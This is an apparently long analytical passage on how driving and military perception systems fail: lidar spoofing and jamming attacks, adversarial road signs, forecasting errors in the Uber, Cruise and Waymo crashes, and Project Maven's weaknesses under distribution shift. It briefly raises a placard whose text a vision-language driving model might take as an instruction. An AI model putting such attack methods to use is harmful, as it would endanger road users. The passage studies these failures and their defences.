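The Horizon results are convincing because a detector that never missed the pedestrian between 20 and 30 metres in ordinary conditions missed almost every time under attack. The AT128 results are convincing only at longer range, since the detector did no worse under attack between 20 and 30 metres and did better in the last 10 metres. Sato and colleagues attribute the attack's weaker results at close range to it sometimes failing to detect the lidar's light.

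The 20-metre distance was chosen because it is the braking distance from 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. Half a second of delay adds another 8 metres, and on packed snow the braking distance alone is about 71 metres. With stopping distances this long, an attack that works only at long range could cause a collision.

In the high-speed tests, which measured what a detector reported, the software did not steer or brake. To test its driving, the team used a small vehicle running Autoware.ai, an older version of the open-source program. The vehicle normally stopped 7 metres from an inflatable car, but under attack it drove into the car at no more than 5 km/h. In another test, at up to 15 km/h, it stopped for a false wall and remained stopped for as long as the attack lasted.

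This vehicle detected obstacles by grouping nearby lidar points, a classical method with no neural network. Retraining a network therefore wouldn't have fixed the failure, which began in the measurements. But the vehicle also used a first-generation lidar, the VLP-32c, and had much less redundancy than a driverless taxi. Waymo builds its own lidars, which outside researchers can't buy and test. Sato and colleagues informed companies that use lidar in automated cars before publishing, and acknowledge that these companies may have their own countermeasures.

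The trials show that a specialist team can hit a moving lidar on a straight, flat road. This is still difficult, as described in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, but that is a poor basis for a safety argument because the equipment improved so much in six years.

### Altered signs on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered road signs had consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving conditions, and claimed to be the first to show this.

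Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested how general such results are. They tried three published methods for hiding signs on four car models from major brands, all from model years 2023 or 2024. Each method generated patterns for stop signs and 25 mph limit signs using two public AI models. Not every car recognised both kinds of sign, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, method and AI model.

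The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 cases. In the other two, it worked in all three runs and hid the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer between models.

Three runs are too few to rule out much for any single combination, because an attack that succeeds half the time still has a one in eight chance of failing all three. The 84 failures together are much stronger evidence that these methods rarely transfer. All the tests took place at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, so they don't cover rain, darkness or normal driving speeds.

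Wang and colleagues also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate seems too high, because it extends the results for one car model to every car the brand sold.

### Cars that remember signs

Memory may be part of the explanation. The researchers showed a sign to a parked car for as little as one second, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. These cars apparently store a sign's type and location until they have passed that location.

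To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. Let p be the chance of success at each of n independent opportunities. The chance of hiding a real sign throughout is

pⁿ

while the chance of making the car accept a false sign at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.5 and n = 5, these come to 3% and 97%. Successive views of a sign resemble each other, so the opportunities aren't independent and the true gap is probably smaller. Wang and colleagues still estimated a large gap for one published method, using printed patterns photographed outdoors and six academic detectors. By their estimates, the method would hide a stop sign from a car with memory 12% of the time but make the car accept a false one 64% of the time.

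Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the one car without it also resisted every attack, and the one car that failed had it. Poor transfer of attacks between models probably accounts for much of the rest.

The 2019 claim and the later test are compatible. The attack is possible, since it fooled one car, but the 28 failures show that it doesn't work on most cars. The low average success rate of 6.67% does little to protect owners of the vulnerable model, because an attacker who knows about the weakness can wait for that model. The lidar attacks transferred better between systems, probably because they corrupt the distance measurements that every detector depends on, whereas a printed pattern exploits weaknesses specific to one network.

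Vision-language models, which process images and text together, may give attacks on driving systems a new way to transfer between models. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, lists several such models designed for planning. An attack on an ordinary sign classifier can only make it choose a wrong label from a fixed list, but a vision-language model might treat the words on a placard as an instruction. Models that can read English process those words in much the same way, so the placard might transfer more easily than a pattern tuned to one network.

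### Varied timing and pulse fingerprinting

Varying when the lidar fires works well against false objects. A spoofer has to predict the firing time, and an error of 10 nanoseconds moves a false point by 1.5 metres, which is enough to blur the outline of a car. Sato and colleagues simulated this defence with five detectors trained on the same data. Attacks using a false car succeeded in 80% to 100% of cases without varied timing, and in 16% to 34% on average with it.

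The benefit depended heavily on the training data. With varied timing, attacks on the same detector design succeeded 10% of the time on average after training on Apollo's data and 100% after training on nuScenes, a public driving dataset. The nuScenes version would report a car from as few as 10 points, so it is good at detecting half-hidden cars and hard to stop from detecting real ones, but easy to fool with a fake one. Tuning a detector never to miss anything therefore leaves it somewhat less protected against false objects.

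Varied timing is a much weaker defence against attacks that hide objects, because the attacker can scatter points at random without predicting the timing. Sato and colleagues rate it as highly effective here too, and it lowered the attacks' success rate against detectors by 35% on average. But in their own driving simulation, which seems the better guide, the car using the Helios lidar crashed every time the attack began at 17 metres or more.

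Fingerprinting has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It prevented every simulated collision with a hidden car, but reduced false objects by only 3% on average, because about 100 false points still got through, enough for many detectors to report an object. The later attack also weakened the protection against hiding. In stationary tests, it removed at least 96% of the points in a limited part of the view from two lidars with fingerprinting.

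More complex fingerprints would help, but they need more pulses per measurement, and eye safety limits the total power. If a lidar divides the same power among N pulses, its range falls to about 1/√N of the original. With four pulses, a 200-metre range would fall to about 100 metres.

Both features also assume that the attack arrives as light. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) investigates electromagnetic interference that disturbs the lidar's internal circuits instead.

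### Checks against other sensors

Comparing lidar data with the camera image should expose a false laser pulse, because the pulse doesn't make a car appear in the image. But the camera data has little effect if lidar dominates the fused result. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on autonomous vehicles, includes this condition in its account of how a lidar error leads to a collision.

Giving the camera more influence helps only when the camera detects what the lidar misses. Suppose a car brakes when either sensor detects a pedestrian, and an attack hides the pedestrian from the lidar 96% of the time. The best clear-weather detector in Mahin and colleagues' experiments found 55% of people by day and 36% at night. If the errors are independent, the car misses the pedestrian in 43% of images by day (0.96 × 0.45) and 61% at night (0.96 × 0.64). These rough figures combine results from different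 experiments, but they show why checking the lidar against the camera is least effective in the dark, when the car depends most on its lidar.

No fixed rule for combining the two sensors handles both attacks well. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an object, one false object is enough to stop it. Requiring both sensors to agree prevents this, but then the car won't brake for a real pedestrian whom the camera misses at night.

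A second lidar offers limited protection against false returns. According to Sato and colleagues, lidars interfere with each other where their views overlap, so usually only one covers each area. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues note that Tesla's driving systems omit lidar and radar. False lidar returns therefore can't affect these systems, but the systems also have no laser measurement to contradict a projected image.

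A car that uses lidar to find its position can check the result against inertial sensors. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that misled lidar localization even in cities and indoors, where earlier attacks often failed because the program had plenty of walls and other features to match. The paper also proposes a defence that compares the lidar's estimate of motion with the inertial one, and reports that it detected the attacks and limited the drift. As with false satellite positions, a slow enough drift could presumably still go undetected.

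### Checks over time

Most self-driving software tracks objects from one scan to the next and briefly keeps an object in memory if the detector loses it. This may explain why the simulated car never crashed when its lidar used fingerprinting. The attack fooled the detector in up to 32% of cases, but Sato and colleagues think this was not often enough to defeat the tracker.

Tracking fails when the gap between detections is too long or the object was never detected. In one simulated run with the Helios, the detector briefly found the stationary car and lost it again, and the vehicle drove into it. An attack that starts at 110 metres can hide a pedestrian before the tracker has any detections of them to store. Storing objects for longer would bridge longer gaps, but it would also preserve false objects for longer, as it does with false road signs.

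A car can also look for signs of the attack itself. Sato and colleagues argue that scattered points form a distinctive random pattern that should be easy to detect. A program may well detect that part of the scan has turned into noise but still be unable to tell which points in it are real. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes the false points as statistically indistinguishable from real ones, so it proposes to reconstruct the scene from the full record of the returning light, which contains more information than the points computed from it.

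Without such a reconstruction, a car that picks up the noise can detect only that part of its view is unreliable. Sato and colleagues suggest slowing down, as human drivers should when they can't see properly. This would make a collision with a hidden pedestrian less likely and less severe, but it would also let anyone with suitable equipment slow traffic at will. The researchers leave open how the car should then recover, because the right response depends on the road and surrounding traffic.

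## Road users that move in ways the system did not expect

A car that keeps an object in memory from one scan to the next can bridge short gaps in detection, as in the lidar tests. It also needs that memory to estimate the object's speed and predict where it will be in a few seconds. In four collisions between 2018 and 2023, one with an Uber car, one with a Cruise car and two with Waymo cars, the automated car detected the pedestrian or vehicle ahead but predicted its movement wrongly.

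### From detections to a forecast

A detector produces a new list of objects for every scan, but the list doesn't link a pedestrian to the same pedestrian in the previous scan. A tracker makes that link by predicting where each known object should be now, pairing each new detection with the nearest prediction and correcting its estimate. This produces a track, which is a record of one object's positions over time. A detection that matches no track starts a new one. Drones that follow a chosen target by camera face a related problem.

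The simplest velocity estimate divides the distance between two positions in a track by the time Δ between them. If each position has a random error of σ, the error in the velocity is about

√2 σ / Δ

When speed is calculated from two positions, each accurate to 10 centimetres and taken a tenth of a second apart, the error is 1.4 m/s, as fast as a person walks. If the positions are taken a full second apart, the error falls to 0.14 m/s. Radar measures speed directly, but only towards or away from the car, so it helps little with someone crossing the road.

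The simplest forecast assumes that the object keeps its velocity v, so that its position after time t is

p(t) = p₀ + vt

where p₀ is its position now. This works well for a second or two, until the object turns or brakes. If a bus brakes at a constant rate a, the forecast puts it ½at² too far ahead. At 2 m/s², that is 4 metres after two seconds and 9 metres after three.

A learned forecaster trains on recordings that show where every road user went next. It receives each road user's recent track and usually a map of the lanes. It typically outputs several possible paths with a probability for each, because a car nearing a junction may turn or go straight on, and the average of those two paths would lead into the corner.

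Researchers measure a forecast's error as the distance between the predicted and the actual position. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean of this distance over all time steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step. Suppose a forecaster predicts that a pedestrian will stand still, but she walks at 1.4 m/s. The prediction is off by 1.4, 2.8, 4.2 and 5.6 metres after one, two, three and four seconds. The ADE over these four steps is 3.5 metres and the FDE is 5.6 metres.

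When a forecaster predicts several paths, often six, the usual score measures only the error of the path closest to what happened, which is lenient. If a pedestrian crosses and one of the six paths predicted it, the error is close to zero, even if the forecaster gave that path a probability of 2% and the planner ignored it. Some studies therefore add a penalty of (1 − p)², where p is the probability given to the closest path, which comes to 0.96 in this example.

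### What a lost track costs

Suppose a pedestrian is 6 metres from a car's path and walks towards it at 1.4 m/s. The car is 80 metres away and travels at 17.4 m/s (63 km/h). She reaches its path after 6/1.4 = 4.3 seconds, and the car reaches the same place after 80/17.4 = 4.6 seconds. Given her velocity, a constant-velocity forecast predicts the collision more than four seconds ahead. If the car's path is 2 metres wide, the car can let her cross without stopping by braking at 1.2 m/s² from the outset.

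Now suppose the tracker repeatedly discards her history and treats her as a new object with no known velocity. The car detects her 6 metres from its path, then 4.6 metres from it after one second, 3.2 metres after two and 1.8 metres after three. Each time, the forecaster predicts that she will stay where she is, so the car keeps its speed. The forecast changes only when she steps into the path. By then the car is 5 metres away, and it needs 22 metres to stop on dry asphalt.

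Even with only one long interruption, a car that recovers her velocity after three seconds has to brake at more than 5 m/s² to let her pass, over four times as hard as it would have at the start.

### Tempe, March 2018

Something very similar happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. A Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving system, with an operator in the driver's seat, struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the system's outputs from its recorded data.

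| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
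| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Uber's system combined an object's track with a goal that depended on the object's class. For example, it normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. Whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as stationary.

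The lost history explains the "stationary" entries but not the others. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the classification had held long enough for the system to use some history, yet it still predicted that she would travel along the lane, perpendicular to her actual movement. Her assigned goal evidently outweighed her few recorded positions. Classifying her correctly might not have fixed the prediction immediately, because the system gave pedestrians away from a crosswalk no explicit goal and could predict a crossing only if it continuously classified them as pedestrians and observed their velocity.

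At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system treated her as a stationary object and planned to pass on her right, the side she was walking towards. At 1.2 seconds it detected an emergency but withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. By then the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, so by design it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually. The car hit her at about 39 mph (63 km/h).

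Removing the delay alone would have helped only somewhat, because the system also limited how quickly its braking could build up, to 5 m/s³. At that rate, 1.2 seconds of braking would have slowed the car by ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 m/s, or 13 km/h. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s³, which would have slowed the car by about 26 km/h in the same time, with the same maximum braking of 7 m/s².

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's system drove. Volvo simulated how that braking system would have responded to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. In 17 of them, the car slowed down enough to give her time to walk out of the way. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

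The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. This is a fair finding about a test car whose developer expected it to fail sometimes, but a car without an operator has no one to intervene when it fails.

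Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and it removed the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software correctly classified the woman when she was 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Because several things changed at once, including the classification itself, the simulation can't show how much keeping the earlier positions helped. Uber reported no increase in false alarms from removing the delay, but it was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

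### The Cruise bus, March 2023

In San Francisco on 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible coupling. Cruise described the collision in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator. The car detected both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop ahead of it. The bus then moved into the car's lane, and its rear section hid the front one. Shortly afterwards, the bus slowed down.

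The car could still detect the rear section, but its software predicted how the whole bus would move from how the hidden front section was expected to behave. It calculated that the front was still moving forward and that the rear would move with it, so the car braked too late. Associated Press' *GM Cruise recalls 300 robotaxis after crash involving bus* (2023) reports that Cruise called the crash a fender-bender and said nobody was hurt.

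This is nearly the reverse of the error in Tempe. Uber's system discarded positions it needed, while Cruise's relied on an outdated estimate of the bus's hidden front section despite having newer measurements of the visible rear. A system should usually remember hidden objects, since a pedestrian who walks behind a parked van is still there. But its estimate of their position should become less certain with every second, and here the measurements of the rear should have corrected it, because the two halves of a bus can't move independently for long.

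A software release on 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash, introduced the faulty behaviour. Cruise installed an update two days after the crash and decided on 29 March to file a recall covering 300 vehicles. The company determined that the error would not recur in the same situation, but it didn't describe what it had changed in the software.

### The towed pickup, December 2023

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was towing a pickup backwards along a center turn lane. The pickup's trailing wheels pointed to one side, so it travelled at an angle and stuck out into the traffic lane to the right. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a Waymo car in that lane approached from behind and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both impacts were at low relative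 speed. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) states that neither car had riders and nobody was injured.

The company attributed both collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck, which led the software to predict the pickup's movement incorrectly. Waymo doesn't say which path it predicted, but a mismatch can easily mislead a forecaster. Wheeled vehicles normally travel along the line they point in. If a forecaster relies on this and the pickup moves at 10 m/s with its body turned 15 degrees from its direction of travel, the predicted path drifts sideways by

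10 × sin 15° = 2.6 metres

every second. Depending on the direction of the drift, the forecaster could conclude that the pickup was about to leave the lane.

Waymo began installing a fix on 20 December and had updated all 444 affected vehicles by 12 January 2024. It filed the recall in February, after several discussions with the regulator. In the filing, Waymo calls the configuration "exceptionally rare", which is plausible even though it caused two collisions within minutes. Both cars ran the same software and met the same tow truck, so the second collision was hardly independent of the first. A crash estimate that treats each car's risk as independent would not account for this kind of common-cause failure across a fleet.

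### Learned forecasters on unfamiliar roads

None of the companies has published how often its forecaster is wrong. Academic researchers publish more of their results, but they test smaller forecasters and often mix unfamiliar scenes with familiar but harder ones.

*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) divided about 45,000 recorded scenes from Waymo's public motion dataset in several ways. In one version, the test scenes had road layouts unlike those in training. In another, the test scenes were the 15% that scored highest for safety relevance, such as those where several vehicles cross the path of the vehicle being forecast. The table compares four forecasters on familiar scenes and on the withheld test scenes. The errors are FDEs for the best of six predicted paths, and a conflict is a predicted path that comes within 25 centimetres of another road user's actual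 path.

| Forecaster | FDE, new layouts | FDE, riskier scenes | Conflicts, riskier scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBot | 2.53 → 3.46 m (+37%) | 2.76 → 3.35 m (+21%) | 2.2% → 3.2% |
| SceneTransformer | 3.88 → 4.56 m (+17%) | 3.83 → 4.14 m (+8%) | 6.4% → 7.8% |
| Wayformer | 2.72 → 2.93 m (+8%) | 2.11 → 2.36 m (+11%) | 5.2% → 6.6% |
| MTR | 3.24 → 3.49 m (+8%) | 3.19 → 3.52 m (+11%) | 5.5% → 7.0% |

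When the scenes were divided at random, the FDE changed by about 1% or less.

The increase in error on new layouts is the more convincing sign of distribution shift. The withheld roads were mostly long and straight, with fewer crossings than the training roads, so they look easier to a person. A simple network that used only the vehicle's past movement, without a map or data on other road users, had a slightly lower FDE on them than on the familiar roads. The four more capable forecasters all did worse on the new roads, perhaps because they had learned to depend on details of the training layouts. The riskier scenes are harder in themselves, so some of the increase there would probably remain even after training on similar scenes. Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per division, which makes small differences between the models unreliable.

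Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, trained motion forecasters on Waymo's dataset and tested them on Argoverse 2, another public dataset, and vice versa. Their results allow a fairer comparison, between two versions of a model on the same Argoverse scenes. The final displacement error (FDE) for the best of six paths after 4.1 seconds was 0.70 metres when the QCNet model was trained on Argoverse and 1.21 metres when it was trained on Waymo, an increase of 73%. The error for another model, FMAE, also rose by 73%, from 0.79 to 1.37 metres.

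The Waymo training set was more than twice as large, so more data didn't make up for the difference between the datasets. A much smaller model that can only predict smooth polynomial curves had a smaller increase in error, from 0.92 to 1.20 metres. But the two datasets differ in sensors, measurement noise and how their creators chose scenes, as well as in location, so these figures don't isolate the effect of moving to a new city.

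In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) avoid much of this problem by withholding one city from a single dataset. They tested planners that turn camera and other sensor data directly into a path. Without Pittsburgh in the training data, LTF and DiffusionDrive lost about 11 points out of 100 on Pittsburgh scenes and less than one point in the other cities. A planner without sensors lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so most of the larger drop probably comes from unfamiliar surroundings rather than local driving behaviour.

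The standard test would not have revealed this, because 89.6% of its scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. *The Constant Eye* used the same collection for its tests of snow and dusk, so its clear-weather scores may also be partly due to remembered places. However, Poh and colleagues report that an earlier test without Pittsburgh found no drop for another planner, DrivoR, on a benchmark that partly uses computer-generated views.

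### Rare manoeuvres

Much of the evidence on manoeuvres like those in the crashes comes from individual examples. *SAIL* (2026) compares forecasters on vehicles that brake hard. The baseline models tend to react late and predict a stopping point beyond the real one, so a car behind such a vehicle would overestimate its room to brake, as the Cruise car did behind the bus. *Differentiable Semantic Meta-Learning Framework for Long-Tail Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving* (2025) proposes a forecaster for rare events, but still reports a failure on a vehicle reversing along a two-way road. The model predicts that the vehicle will drive forwards, because vehicles on such roads nearly always do.

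*Controllable and Photorealistic Pedestrian Risky Motion Generation for End-to-End Driving Safety Evaluation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the situation in Tempe. The study used conflicts from real traffic videos to generate 88 realistic scenes with dangerous pedestrian behaviour. The average safety score of seven end-to-end driving models fell from 88.8 to 47.4 in these scenes. Part of the drop may come from situations in which even a careful driver would struggle, and testing human drivers on the same scenes would help to show how much.

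Adding more varied recordings can reduce ordinary forecasting errors. *DeepUrban* (2026) reports reductions of up to 44% on the public nuScenes dataset after adding drone recordings of traffic in Munich. It is less clear whether this helps with events so rare that the added recordings don't contain them either.

### Distribution shift or design?

The towed pickup is the clearest case of distribution shift. Few recordings can contain a vehicle that moves backwards and partly sideways in traffic for minutes at a time, so a forecasting model trained on them would probably learn that vehicles travel in the direction they face. Waymo hasn't said whether that assumption came from training data or from a rule an engineer wrote.

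Design choices contributed more to the Tempe crash than distribution shift did. A person pushing a bicycle at night may well have been out-of-distribution for the classifier, which would explain why its output kept changing, though the NTSB doesn't describe the training images. But Uber's engineers had designed the system to discard an object's history whenever its label changed. Without that rule, the system could have mislabelled the pedestrian and still estimated her speed correctly. The system also didn't account for people crossing outside crosswalks, which is common. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, so more test miles there were unlikely to have fixed these problems.

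The bus crash looks even less like the result of a change in the outside world. Cruise's software changed with the January release, while articulated buses remained a normal part of San Francisco traffic. Distribution shift may still have played a part in the testing, if the scenes Cruise used to check the release did not include a braking bus with its front section hidden.

A constant-velocity forecast would have been roughly right about the woman in Tempe and the pickup in Phoenix, since both kept moving steadily. Applied to the visible rear of the bus, it would have lagged behind the braking but probably caught up within about a second. It is therefore an attractive backup, with the car slowing down if either the main forecast or this one predicts a collision. But it would also predict a collision with everyone who walks briskly up to the kerb and stops there, and Uber delayed its emergency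 braking because of false alarms of this kind.

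## Military target recognition and drones that follow a moving target

Armies use neural networks much like those in driverless cars to find vehicles and people in images from drones and satellites. Some drones can also use a camera to follow a chosen object. Distribution shift can happen faster in war than in city driving, because armies can move the software to new terrain within days and the people it searches for often try to hide.

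### Project Maven in the snow

The US Department of Defense started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and later extended it to satellite images. The best-known figures on its accuracy come from Bloomberg. York (2024), in *NYT*, a Kyiv Independent summary of American reporting, writes that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while the software did so close to 60% of the time, and 30% in snow.

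A halving is a much larger loss than Mahin and colleagues measured with street images, where snow lowered detectors' scores by 16% to 24%. The view from above may explain some of the difference. In a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, a tank 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide takes up about 23 by 12 pixels, and snow on it removes much of its contrast with the ground. A camera at street level would still capture its dark sides and tracks.

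York gives no figure for soldiers in snow. If their rate also halved, to 42%, the software was no more sensitive to snow than people were. It is also unclear whether the 60% is the share of real tanks that the software found or the share of its "tank" labels that were right. A detector can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

The Pentagon has not published the design of the test, so outsiders can't resolve this. Kraus (2026) notes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that Project Maven has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years. The figures are also old. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the targeting platform built around these detectors as dramatically better than in 2024 but gives no accuracy figures.

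### Why the Pentagon kept a detector that soldiers could beat

Comparing 84% with 60% makes sense only if a soldier looks at every image. The chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. If analysts have time for 1% of the images and find 84% of the tanks in them, they find less than 1% of all the tanks, while software that checks every image finds 60%, or 30% in snow.

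The software also produces many false detections. *The AI that transformed American warfare* (2026), The Economist's review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, reports ten per square kilometre long after the software was deployed in Ukraine. Suppose 20 tanks stand in an area of 50 square kilometres. If the software finds 12 of them and produces 500 false detections, about 2% of its detections are tanks. If it finds only 6 in snow, with as many false detections, the share falls to about 1%. The real share is probably higher, since the ten false detections presumably include every kind of object the software labels.

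A person therefore has to check the output. At five seconds per detection, checking all 512 takes about 43 minutes, which is tedious but possible. The check removes false detections but doesn't recover tanks that the software missed. If a soldier recognises 84% of the tanks among the detections, the software and the soldier together find 50% of all the tanks (0.60 × 0.84), and 25% in snow.

The check can also become a formality. Kraus quotes an officer who described approving the software's conclusions one after another in a "rapid staccato". On its busiest day, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to pass 267 possible targets to Ukraine. That number shows how fast the process had become, but it doesn't show whether the detections were right.

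### From Afghanistan to the Philippines

In another comparison from Manson's book, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground, according to *The AI that transformed American warfare*. This looks like covariate shift, because the background changed but the definition of a person didn't. A network trained on Afghan footage can learn to recognize people as dark shapes against pale ground, much as a car detector can learn to rely on the dark road under a car.

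But jungle also hides people, which local training data can't fix. To separate the effect of unfamiliar surroundings from that of the trees, someone would have to train a model on Philippine footage and test it there. If it reached 70%, the whole loss came from unfamiliar surroundings, but if it reached only 40%, most of the loss came from the trees. Manson also works for Bloomberg and wrote about the 18th Airborne Corps' use of Maven before the book, so the snow and jungle figures probably come from the same reporting and don't confirm each other.

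Much other evidence shows that Maven's early models were poor. During the first deployment, in Somalia in 2017, they labelled clouds as flying school buses. In Afghanistan a year later, they mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. Kraus writes that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong and that the special forces in Somalia disconnected the software. Yet during a live raid in Somalia, it detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human analysts had noticed, which suggests that a detector that is usually wrong can still be useful if its errors differ from those of its users.

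### Retraining during a war

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the American target recognition models had not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks, as Manson explains in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*. The Americans collected more satellite images and had companies retrain the models overnight, partly on images of the long column of Russian vehicles heading for Kyiv.

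This seems to have worked, in that the models began to detect objects. But a column on a main road is a narrow sample. A network trained on it could learn that tanks stand in rows on asphalt, and then do worse on a single tank at the edge of a wood. The models also performed poorly on tanks that had lost their turrets. The correct label for these depends on the purpose, since someone counting working tanks needs them labelled "wreck" even though they are still recognisably tanks.

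*The AI that transformed American warfare* estimates that one algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, and reports that the project narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for Ukraine. If algorithms are chosen by their test scores, the best scores can overstate how well those algorithms work. Suppose that 1,500 models each have a true success rate of 60%, and each is tested on a different set of 400 images. By chance alone, the best would score about 68%, but its success rate in the field would still be 60%, even if conditions had not changed.

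CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes how Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets, which lets developers update them quickly as the other side changes its camouflage and tactics. Quick retraining is a reasonable response to an opponent who adapts, but each update makes earlier test results less informative and can introduce new errors. For example, a routine software release caused Cruise's robotaxis to mispredict the movement of a bus.

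### A missile from a different angle

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program for recognising missiles (listed in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep*, 13 December). According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first worked with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was then right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence was 90%.

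Geometry alone can make this a hard change. From a camera that looks down at an angle θ below the horizontal, an upright object of height L has an apparent length of

L cos θ

A 10-metre missile standing upright on its launcher appears 8.7 metres long to a camera pointed 30 degrees below horizontal. At 85 degrees it appears only 0.9 metres long, and the long thin shape the program learned has nearly disappeared. A missile lying flat would keep its length from above, but its outline and shadow would still change.

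The sensor and the number of missiles changed along with the viewing angle, so people overstate what this shows when they cite it as a test of viewing angle, as they often do. A proper test would change one factor at a time, as Mallak and Maalouf did with season and weather. Simpson also gave his figures from memory at a public event and did not give the number of images.

The gap between confidence and accuracy matters more than the exact percentages. At 90% confidence, an operator expects 10 errors in 100 detections, but here there were about 75. Checking only detections with a confidence below 80% makes sense on familiar images. With the new sensor, an operator following that rule would miss most of the errors, because the program assigned them high confidence.

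Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. He is right about the low accuracy, since training on images from above would surely have helped. The overconfidence is harder to excuse, because no training set will contain every angle and sensor, and an operator most needs a low confidence value in the cases it leaves out. Overconfidence is also not inevitable after a shift. The YOLO detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested in snow and at night had average calibration gaps below 0.03, compared with 0.65 here.

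Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, told Defense One that this kind of brittleness comes from too many training images of one type. A car company can send out more cars to photograph pedestrians from every side, but pictures of another country's missiles are much harder to get, so developers increasingly generate artificial ones. As with artificial snow, results from these images may not carry over to real missiles.

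### Eight Marines and a cardboard box

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tested a detector meant to warn a squad when people approached. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the story from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*. Marines walked around in front of the system for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight of them tried to touch it without being detected.

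All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and giggled all the way, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

If the Marines' attempts were independent and the detector had a 50% chance of noticing each one, all eight would get through only once in 256 trials. The result is compatible with a detection rate of up to about 31% (at the usual 95% level). But this rate depends as much on the Marines' choices as on the detector. They had spent a week providing its training data, so they had a good idea of what the data contained and chose movements that were missing from it. Unlike the researchers who altered road signs, they needed no computation or access to a network.

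A human guard would probably have noticed a box moving across open ground, because a guard can find something suspicious without recognising it as a person. An alarm triggered by anything of roughly human size that comes closer would have caught the box and the tree, but it would also go off for deer, dogs and windblown rubbish, and soldiers tend to switch off a device that sounds all day.

Making the detector more likely to report people causes a similar problem. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a sensor company's demonstration in October 2020, in which targeting software marked a walking person and a tree as identical targets. This is the opposite of the error DARPA's detector made when it missed a person behind a tree. Mistaking a tree for a person wastes a soldier's time if the system only gives warnings, but in a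 weapon, confusing people with objects can kill someone.

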